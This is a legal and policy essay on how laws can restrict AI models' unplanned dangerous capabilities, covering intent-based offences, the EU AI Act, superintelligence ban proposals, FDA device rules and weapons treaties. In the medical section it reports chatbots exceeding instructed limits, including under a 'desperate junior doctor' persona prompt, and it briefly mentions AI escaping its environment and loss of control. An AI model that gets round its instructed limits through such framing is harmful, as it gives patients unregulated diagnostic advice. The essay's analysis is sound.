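A general-purpose AI model with an unplanned hacking skill meets neither requirement of Article 6, because its developer did not design it primarily for crime and does not intend anyone to commit crimes with it. Someone who trains the same model further to attack banks has adapted it, and may be guilty. The treaty also lets countries make possession a crime only above a certain number of items, because a large stock suggests criminal intent. The number of copies is of little use as evidence for AI, since a single copy of a model can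 assist with any number of attacks.

Germany's version of the offence covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Security professionals feared it would make their ordinary tools illegal, and several people, including the head of a security company and a professor, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009, the Court declined to take up their complaints because it saw no real risk that the complainants would be prosecuted. It said that someone must have developed or modified the program with the intention of using it for crime, and that the program's suitability for crime was not enough. The intention must also show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in marketing plainly aimed at illegal uses. The complainants also handled some genuine malware, but because they did so to test security, they lacked the intent to prepare an offence.

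The ruling gave researchers much of the certainty they wanted. It also does not cover a tool that is extremely effective for committing crimes if its maker created and advertised it for another purpose. This exclusion matters little for ordinary security software, which usually does roughly what its author planned, but an AI model's most dangerous capability may have nothing to do with what its developer planned.

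The UK has applied the same approach to AI. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. Possessing or supplying such a thing is also an offence, and the maximum sentence is five years. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, a definition broad enough to cover a model's weights. If a company commits the offence with a director's "consent or connivance", the director is guilty too.

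The main limit on the offence is the phrase "for use for". An ordinary image model might be able to produce abuse images because of what it learned from millions of photographs, but nobody made it for that use. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, for instance by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and who sometimes sell the results.

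People further down the supply chain face a stricter test. If an offender adapts a model and uploads it to a website that distributes models, anyone charged with supplying it has a defence only if they prove that they did not know what it was and "did not have cause to suspect". A supplier who ignored obvious warning signs could therefore be convicted without knowing what the model was. Another offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does require intent. It covers running or helping to run an internet service "with the intention of facilitating" child abuse, and carries up to ten years in prison.

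Testing whether a model can make abuse images needs its own exception, because if the model can, the test produces an illegal image. The Act has defences for crime prevention, the intelligence services and the communications regulator, Ofcom. According to the factsheet, it also lets a minister authorise relevant organisations to possess image generators for purposes such as testing what models can do. Without such permission, a careful developer might be unable to check for the ability lawfully.

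The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but this offence did not take effect that day. The law firm DWF, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), notes that only certain provisions began on 29 June. The government's legislation website, which is not always up to date, still lists the image-generator offence as not yet in force, with no start date. Parallel offences in the Act cover tools for making fake intimate images of adults. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on these parallel offences, published in October.

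### Objective, effect and missing safeguards

The EU's AI Act relies less on intent. Article 5 prohibits the use of certain manipulative techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The word "effect" means that a company can break the rule without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the harm need not be intentional either.

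Intent still matters to some extent, because the techniques must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for keeping people in conversation, and the chatbot learns to make lonely users feel guilty about leaving. The company did not plan this, and its lawyers would argue that nobody manipulated anyone purposefully. A regulator might reply that "purposefully" describes how the technique works, whatever the company intended. The neighbouring ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social situation would be easier to apply to such a case, because it also covers objective or effect but omits the word "purposefully".

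The EU could require less proof of intent than a criminal statute would, partly because the penalties are administrative fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and gives 2 August 2025 as the start of enforcement.

The newest prohibition in Article 5 comes closest to a solution for unplanned capabilities. It followed an outcry over fake nude images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI (Khaleej Times, *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*). Since 2 December 2026, it has covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. People call it the ban on nudification apps, but it also covers systems that aren't nudification apps.

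The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban, prohibits supplying a system on either of two grounds. The first is that producing such material is the system's "intended purpose". The second applies even without that purpose, if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

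A business or other organisation that uses a system breaks the ban only if it does so "for the purpose of generating or manipulating" the material. A supplier breaks the ban if it has that purpose, or if generating or manipulating the material is a foreseeable effect of the system and the system also lacks safeguards.

Applied to some imaginary products, the supply rule would probably work as follows.

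| Product | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs without their consent | Prohibited | Intended purpose |
| A general image editor that undresses people on a plain request, with no safeguards | Prohibited | Foreseeable, reproducible and unprotected |
| The same editor with reliable filters and prompt repairs when users find a gap | Permitted | Adequate safeguards, although the ability remains in the model |
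| An editor that produced one such image and cannot be made to do it again | Permitted | Not reproducible |
| A model that can do it only after extensive retraining | Permitted for the original supplier | Needs significant technical modification |

The ban applies to the second product even though its developer may have wanted only to help people change the colour of a coat, because a reasonable person would have expected the other result. This standard resembles negligence and covers unplanned capabilities if they were foreseeable. If an ability was unforeseeable, the supplier does not breach the ban at first, but it can hardly claim not to expect the ability once users have reported it.

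Euronews (2026) reported in May, after negotiators reached a provisional deal, that developers of large models would be directly responsible if people used their systems to create non-consensual nudes. Under the narrower final text, a supplier with adequate safeguards does not break the ban just because one determined user gets around them.

It is still unsettled how reliable the safeguards must be. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and people can also go directly to court.

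This method may be hard to apply to hacking. Everyone already knows that image models can produce nudes, and blocking non-consensual ones barely affects ordinary photo editing. A filter that reliably blocked all help with exploits would also block much of the work of people who fix security flaws. If nobody has thought of an ability yet, legislators cannot name the outcome that safeguards must prevent.

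### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

Campaigners have proposed much broader bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at most intellectual tasks. Several companies say they want to build it, and Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Regulators enforcing a ban on aiming for superintelligence would therefore have plenty of evidence of intent at first, but companies could soon remove the word from their plans and continue the same research.

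*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, is designed to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It therefore covers building superintelligence as well as intending to build it, and most of its safety conditions concern AI systems rather than their developers' intentions. *Note 1* (2024), a short critique of the plan, lists them. AIs must not improve other AIs, must not be capable of breaking out of their environment, and must not be "unbounded", which roughly means that nobody can reliably predict and limit their abilities. Their general intelligence must also stay below a superhuman level.

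A developer who reached superintelligence by accident would still break several of these conditions. To prevent such accidents, the plan also forbids steps that could lead to them. For example, its ban on AIs improving AIs is partly meant to prevent an "unforeseen intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI rapidly builds a better one.

*Note 1* objects that this condition is too burdensome and too vague. The condition would forbid AI from playing a "major role" in improving AI while allowing trivial help such as correcting typing errors. But programmers often let an AI tool write a function and then edit it, and it is unclear when such help becomes major. *Note 1* also calls the threat of superintelligence "by accident" fairly controversial. The objection about vagueness seems right. A rule that covers accidents can't depend on the developer's intent, so it has to restrict a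 lot of ordinary work that might lead to one.

The Future of Life Institute launched the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording. The signatories include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

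The Statement does not mention intent, and "development" can mean either working towards superintelligence or bringing it into existence. Under the first reading, a company that only wanted a better office assistant has not broken the ban, even if the assistant turns out to be superintelligent. Under the second, the company has broken the ban but may find out only after training.

The second reading fits the campaign's purpose better. Hardin defines superintelligence by what it can do, and the signatories worry about losing control of it, a risk that doesn't depend on how it came to be built. Stuart Russell, another signatory, calls the Statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Such a requirement could apply to any company whose work might produce superintelligence. The Statement doesn't specify what a company should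 do if it already has a superintelligent model, for example whether to delete it, isolate it or hand it to a government. That omission is reasonable in a one-sentence appeal, but a statute would have to settle the question. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is one attempt to write such a statute.

### Accidents, ignorance and general aims

The most obvious gap in an intent-based ban is that it doesn't cover genuine accidents. Suppose a company trains a model to help chemists find new medicines, and the model turns out to be excellent at designing poisons, which nobody at the company wanted or expected. A ban on developing AI for chemical weapons wouldn't apply, and it wouldn't specify what the company should do next.

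The threat of punishment can make a company more careful even if it can't deter people from doing what they don't know they are doing, so defenders are only partly right if they reply that punishing the company would be pointless. Food companies take more care over hygiene when the law penalises contamination regardless of fault, and an AI company facing a similar penalty might filter its training data or test more often. It may still be unfair to punish someone who did take care, though a fine or an order to withdraw the model is easier to justify than prison.

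Intent-based rules can also discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities. If knowledge is part of the crime, a test that reveals such an ability creates evidence against the company, which the company can avoid by not running the test. A company could also test the model with little elicitation, making only a weak effort to bring out its abilities, and keep the reassuring score on file. Researchers who want to publish their findings would face the most legal risk.

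General aims cause a different problem. A developer who tells its staff to make the next model better at everything does not have the purpose, in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense, of making it better at hacking, persuasion or chemistry, even though it has in a sense asked for all three. Someone can want a better general assistant without having any of its dangerous skills in mind.

Knowledge fits this case better, because the developer may be practically certain that a large improvement in programming will bring some improvement in hacking. In English law, *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, allows a jury to find that a person intended a result if it was virtually certain to follow and the person realised this. But under this test, almost every company that builds a good programming model could be said to intend better hacking, so the test would not separate honest developers from criminal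 ones. Legislators could avoid this by specifying how much hacking ability is too much, but they would then be relying mainly on a measured capability.

### Wilful blindness and recklessness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed there was a high probability that it existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as though it had known that it was encouraging patent infringement.

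If early tests suggest that a new model is very good at breaking into computers, and a manager cancels the remaining tests to keep the result out of the files, that could well be wilful blindness. The doctrine is less useful against a company that never planned any tests, since doing nothing is not obviously a deliberate step. It also requires belief in a particular fact, whereas a developer may be sure that its next model will have some dangerous ability without thinking any specific one highly probable.

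Recklessness is a more promising standard because it requires only awareness of a substantial risk, and a risk can be substantial even when the harm is unlikely. A developer that thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model will help novices make a biological weapon may be reckless if it continues without precautions. Published trends, such as AISI's measurements of models' hacking skill, make it harder for a developer to deny that it was aware of the risk.

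The *Model Penal Code* sets recklessness as the minimum mental state when a statute names none. In a state that followed the Code on this point, a ban on making models with a specified ability would cover reckless developers even if it named no mental state.

Recklessness is difficult to prove because the risk must also be unjustifiable and the lapse gross. A jury would have to weigh better medicines and software against a danger that may never materialise. If every leading developer takes the same risk, the defendant will argue that its conduct was normal. Developers also still have some incentive not to look for dangers, because a developer that has never considered the danger is at most negligent. That incentive is weaker, though, since a general warning can make a company aware of the risk, and a large developer can hardly avoid such warnings.

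### Knowledge after discovery

A ban can also focus on what the developer does after learning that its model has an unplanned capability. Even if the capability arose by accident, keeping, selling or releasing the model from then on is a new decision made with knowledge of the capability.

The UK's image-generator offence works partly in this way. Someone who receives an illegal image generator without asking for it has a defence only if they did not keep it "for an unreasonable time". An internet company that unknowingly stores one for a user is not liable if it promptly removes the file or blocks access once it learns what the file is. Both provisions excuse initial ignorance and set a deadline for acting once it ends. The same approach could give an AI developer a fixed period after a worrying test result to restrict the model or report it.

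A prohibition that depends on intent can cover a capability discovered after development only if the statute forbids something that people do after the discovery, such as possession, supply or use. A ban on "developing" a model for a forbidden purpose may not apply, because the development is already over. Knowledge also would not be enough under the Budapest Convention, which requires direct intent that the tool will be used for crime. A company that releases a model knowing that some customers will misuse it does not necessarily want them to.

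The law would also have to say which releases are acceptable. After Anthropic learned how well Mythos Preview could hack, it gave the model to selected partners so they could repair their software. A simple ban on knowingly supplying a model that can hack that well would have made this a crime. An exception for defensive work would protect such a programme, but regulators would then have to judge the partners' purposes as well as the developer's.

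A rule that applies only once a developer knows about a dangerous ability also leaves developers with a reason not to look for one, unless the law requires testing. And for models with downloadable weights, discovery may come too late. If a company publishes the weights in March and an outsider finds a dangerous ability in May, the company made the decision to release before it knew about the danger. It can delete its own copy and take down the download page, but it cannot recall the copies other people already have.

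## Product rules that depend on the maker's stated purpose

Prosecutors who apply an intent-based ban have to work out what a developer wanted. Product regulators usually have an easier job, because they can read a product's intended purpose in the maker's labels, instructions and marketing.

The use a maker states for a product determines its risk class, which in turn determines the maker's duties. If a company sells an electronic probe for checking whether a child has a fever, the probe is a medical device and the company must follow medical rules on accuracy, testing and instructions. Those rules don't apply to a nearly identical probe sold for checking whether a chicken is cooked, because it is a kitchen gadget.

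Rules based on the maker's stated purpose work well for thermometers. A wrong reading matters more when taking a child's temperature than when cooking chicken, and a laboratory can test a medical thermometer across the range of human body temperatures. Some parents will use a kitchen thermometer on a child, but a thermometer has few possible uses.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose AI models with older systems that do one job, such as scoring loan applications. The developer of a loan-scoring system starts with the task, trains the system on past cases with known outcomes, and tests it on cases held back from training. Evaluators know what to measure and which inputs to expect, and they can repeat each other's tests. A language model's developer has no such task to test against, and customers later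 use the model for children's stories, contracts, computer code or job applications. Even a long list of uses drawn up by the developer could omit one that causes trouble.

Unplanned capabilities fit these rules even less well. A maker can't list a capability it doesn't know about, and if it does know, it has a commercial reason not to mention it, because naming a regulated use brings legal duties.

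### How the AI Act outgrew its first design

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by whether its risks were unacceptable, high or limited, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). Much of that sorting depended on a system's intended purpose, and the law keeps the proposal's definition of that term. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines it as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". That includes the context and conditions of use, as the provider specifies them in its instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

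Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk if its provider intends it to be a regulated product, such as a lift, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check that product. A system can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in an annex to the Act, including uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it.

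The proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, addressed this that November, when Slovenia chaired its meetings. Its *Presidency compromise text* (2021) stated that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying explanation, which lists image recognition, video generation, question answering and translation as typical functions of these systems.

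It was logical that, if duties follow from a product's purpose, a product without a purpose would carry no duties. The gap this left in the text was only partial, since any company that gave such a system a regulated purpose would have legally become its provider. But the company that had built the system, and knew most about it, would have had no duties. The Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* found "lights and shadows, but also some gaps" in the text as a whole.

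France took over the Council presidency in 2022 and reversed the approach. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) would have required a general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose to meet many of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation and accuracy. Companies would have had to read "intended purpose" in those requirements as "possible use".

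That change of wording nearly replaced the maker's stated purpose with the system's capability as the test. But it only counted possible uses already on the Act's high-risk list, so a model would have been covered for being able to sort job applications but not for being able to break into computers.

The French text also let providers opt out by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. They had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Any well-informed provider of a system that takes requests in ordinary language has reasons to expect some misuse, so almost nobody could have opted out if the test were read strictly. Under a loose reading, a sentence in the manual would have been enough. Smaller companies were exempt from the general-purpose duties altogether, although a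 company's size is a poor guide to what its model can do.

The Council adopted its formal position in December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that governments left the Commission to adapt the duties for general-purpose systems later, through implementing acts (detailed rules made under a law).

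In June 2023, the European Parliament instead proposed duties for the developers of foundation models, its name for large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. These duties would apply to the model itself, before anyone had chosen a use for it. A later note by the Council of the EU compares the two approaches and describes both as attempts to share responsibility more fairly along the supply chain. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules like the Parliament's and argued for codes of conduct.

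Negotiators settled the definition in December. The French text of 2022 had relied on the provider's intent, defining a general-purpose system as one that "is intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". A year and a half later, the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) used a test based on ability, covering any model that "displays significant generality". That test is now in the law, which also has a separate chapter on these models.

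Under that chapter, developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have further duties. None of these duties depends on the developer's stated purpose. The European Parliament's briefing describes the Act as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

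Intended purpose still decides which systems are high-risk. Legislators made it more important in one respect when they narrowed the definition of a safety component in the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act. According to the amendment's explanatory passage on EUR-Lex, the old wording risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, and a safety function should be one of the system's intended purposes.

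### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Product law has long recognised that people don't always follow the instructions. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants tells its customers to read every application. A busy manager might easily reject the bottom half of the list unread. The company has to consider that risk and do something about it, for example by changing how the software displays the ranking.

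The duty to plan for foreseeable misuse mostly doesn't reach unplanned capabilities, because it applies only to providers of systems that are already high-risk. It adds to what those providers must do but doesn't make any other system high-risk. If the same company sold a general writing assistant and had properly excluded hiring as a use, it would not take on the duties of a high-risk provider just because a manager used the assistant to rank applicants.

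The definition also concerns how people behave, whereas what the system can do may be the surprise. A provider can easily foresee that criminals will ask a model for help with a break-in, but if it has never tested for this, it may not know whether the model can give useful help.

Discovering after the sale that a system already had an ability does not require a new assessment either, because the system has not changed. The Act requires a provider to reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change to the system that the original assessment did not foresee.

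### Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding every high-risk use in its terms of service if its examples, sales materials or general presentation promote a forbidden use. Otherwise, if a provider's own words define the purpose, it could seemingly avoid the rules through its terms alone.

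The draft goes further for general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". The legal definition of intended purpose mentions neither foreseeability nor capability, but under the draft both affect how a provider's silence is interpreted.

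The Act provides some support for this. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, a law firm's annotated copy, includes an explanatory passage recognising that general-purpose systems may be high-risk by themselves or as components of other systems.

A provider can still avoid the rule by excluding a use, but the exclusion must be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms probably won't be enough if the company's website shows a recruiter sorting applications. A company that excludes hiring everywhere and never hints otherwise will probably avoid the rule, even if its system is just as good at sorting applications. The draft usefully makes it harder to lie about a product's purpose, but the rule still doesn't depend on what the product can do.

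The list of high-risk uses is another limit. Even a model advertised for every purpose would be high-risk only because of the listed uses. Finding flaws in web browsers is not one of them, so the Commission's broad reading would not make Claude Mythos Preview high-risk because of its hacking skill. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but it has to identify them first.

The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) said businesses could suggest changes until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for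 the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Article 25 and the company that changes the purpose

Under Article 25 of the Act, a business that changes the intended purpose of another provider's system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This rule expressly includes general-purpose systems. A business also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

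CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. If Microsoft's policy forbids customers from using it to screen job applications and someone at a company does so anyway, that company may have changed Copilot's purpose. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the provisions on changing a system's purpose a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers of high-risk AI without realising it.

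DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, starts from the position that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that refers only to the provider's intention. Under the Commission's draft, the answer depends on whether Microsoft's legal terms and marketing consistently exclude hiring. If they did, the customer would become the provider. If they left hiring open, Copilot would already be high-risk, Microsoft would have the provider's duties, and the customer would have the lighter duties of a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

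A customer that becomes the provider must assess the risks of a system whose training it did not see and whose weights it can't inspect. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the original provider must normally help by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But it owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The same exclusion can therefore both pass the duties to the customer and remove the customer's right to help.

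This may be fair to a provider whose customer ignored a plain warning. It serves the job applicants less well, because the organisation responsible for protecting them has the least information. The Act also requires suppliers to agree in writing with providers of high-risk systems on what information and access they will share. Free, open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. A supplier that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign such an agreement.

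Longer supply chains make responsibility harder to trace. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, which may be four separate companies. Sun and colleagues add that the unclear boundary between a model and a system makes it hard to tell which one a company has modified. An unplanned capability can pass down the whole chain without any company having named it as a purpose.

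### Medical advice from a chatbot

The United States has its own version of the test for medical devices. By law, a product is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines that intention as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the label. Evidence of intent can include claims, advertisements, the product's design, the circumstances in which the company distributes it, and the company's knowledge that people use it in ways the company doesn't advertise. Since 2021, however, that knowledge alone has not been enough when doctors use an authorised device for another purpose.

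On paper, the FDA's test reaches further than the European definition, which depends on the provider's own materials. The FDA applied it in a July 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness bands. WHOOP described its blood-pressure feature as a wellness tool. The FDA answered that, whatever the company calls it, estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing conditions such as hypertension.

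In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals' decisions from being classed as a medical device, provided that the professional can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA kept advice for time-critical emergencies outside the exemption, because a doctor may not have time to review those reasons.

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether general chatbots would stay within that exemption. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 instructions drawn from the FDA's guidance, then asked for help with preventive care and emergencies. On preventive care, both models' final answers stayed within the exemption. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's were like those of a medical device, with specific diagnoses or treatments.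 The researchers also tried a prompt in which the user posed as a desperate junior doctor. Between 36% and 80% of those answers were device-like, depending on the model and the instructions.

The test was small, and newer models have since replaced both that it covered. It also measured whether the answers resembled a device's output, not whether they would have harmed a patient. But it showed that telling a model which uses to avoid did not reliably prevent those uses. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that such tools would probably qualify as medical devices if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. Because the companies say the tools are not meant for clinical decisions, the same answer can come from a regulated device or an unregulated chatbot.

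The chatbots now seldom repeat the companies' warnings, so a regulator who read only the terms of service would get a different idea of these products from a patient who used them. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) put 500 medical questions to language models and searched the answers for disclaimers. The share containing one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models interpreting medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

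The FDA has since moved mostly towards lighter regulation. Its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on software for doctors to say it would generally not enforce device rules against some programs that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. It also relaxed its approach to wellness products, including some that estimate blood pressure.

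That same month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot. OpenAI says the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, reply that its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care. They call it an unregulated medical device and argue that the FDA should be obliged to intervene. The "objective intent" test gives them a reasonable argument, particularly because the service is built around health records. The argument would be much harder to make against a general-purpose chatbot that can also answer medical questions, because its design is equally suited to other uses, such as finding recipes, whereas a blood-pressure reading has an obvious medical meaning.

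### The case for regulating uses

Despite these difficulties, Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation, because its risks depend on what people do with it. A children's story may be unsuitable for its readers, a legal document may contain invented cases, and a piece of code may have a security flaw. A rule that covered all of these would have to ignore the details that make each one risky. It would rely on technical features such as the model's size, which are easy to measure but reveal little about any particular harm.

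They also doubt that general tests of the model can fill the gap. Benchmarks are often unlike the work people give these models, so a good score for "reasoning" may be a poor guide to performance in a hospital. They recommend that regulators look at uses and their effects, use technical measures sparingly, and consider everything that could prevent a harm at any stage.

This is largely convincing for hiring, lending and medicine. A hospital knows which patients it treats, which staff will read the answers and what happens if an answer is wrong, while the model's developer knows none of this. Doctors, banks and employers already have regulators who understand their work. If an AI system turns down a qualified applicant because of her age, it makes little difference whether the developer intended the system to screen applications.

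The case for regulating the deployer is less convincing for abilities that are dangerous in almost anybody's hands. It assumes an identifiable organisation that can keep records, answer letters and pay fines. A person who asks a model to write an attack on a water company will not register as a deployer, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities.

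The doubts about testing are also weaker here. A test in which a model has to write a working exploit for a real browser is close to what people fear, whereas a benchmark of reasoning puzzles is very different from work in a hospital. Mythos Preview did so well on such an exploit test that Anthropic could see a problem without knowing what business the customer was in.

A few companies make the most capable models, and an enormous number of businesses use them. If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can restrict it once, whereas regulating by use would mean checking every business that might discover it. This argument is much weaker for biased hiring, which a developer may be unable to fix without knowing the job and the applicants. So there is a good case for basing duties on a model's stated or actual use when the danger comes from the setting, and for triggering them some other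 way when it comes from the ability.

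## The general-purpose criterion in the chemical and biological weapons treaties

Under the general-purpose criterion in the chemical and biological weapons treaties, someone who holds a toxic chemical or a disease agent is in breach if they can offer no acceptable purpose for it. The AI Act's high-risk rules work the opposite way, placing few duties on a company that gives its product no regulated purpose.

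### What the treaties ban

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, countries agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The treaty does not list forbidden germs. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, a legal introduction written for the United Nations, Tuzmukhamedov calls the Article I test a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion.

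The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets out the test in more detail. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals. Toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

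The treaty permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that don't use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

An army can therefore keep a poisonous fuel or cleaning fluid, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty. The same document explains that a police force can't stock nerve gas for catching escaped prisoners, because that type of chemical doesn't fit the purpose, even though the purpose is law enforcement.

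The word "intended" appears in the chemical treaty's test but not in the biological one, which requires a holding to have a justification. Intention is only half of the chemical treaty's test. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide to the negotiations, treats purpose and quantity as separate criteria, and a holder has to satisfy both. A chemist who sincerely wants to study a poison fails the test if he has collected enough of it for an army. Someone who keeps a single vial in order to kill a colleague also fails, because the purpose is not permitted even though the quantity would be normal for a laboratory.

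Quantity also serves as evidence. A government can deny that it wants a weapon, but tanks and shells are harder to explain away. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed a number of people. *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions* (Pearson, 2004) recounts how the United States raised the matter at a treaty conference the following year. Its delegate asked whether a lethal agent had been present "in quantities inconsistent with the provisions of the Convention". The quantity mattered because laboratories may keep some anthrax to test vaccines. The Soviet delegate blamed infected meat. The biological treaty had no inspectors who could check, and it was 1992 before President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

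### Why the negotiators did not rely on a list

Governments had already tried narrower approaches. In 1922, a group of experts at a conference in Washington concluded that they could not restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because industry used several of the gases used in the First World War. They also thought they could not stop research into new ones. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, some members thought laws might limit the quantities, but most considered even that impractical.

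Three years later in Geneva, the American senator Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting gases "intended or designed" for use in war. Scientists advising the conference reported that industry made daily use of all the materials needed to produce them. A French professor saw very little difference between making medicines and making war gases. An export ban would also have left countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to those that had one. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes this as when diplomats discovered the dual-use problem, more or less by accident. They settled for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but lets countries make and store them.

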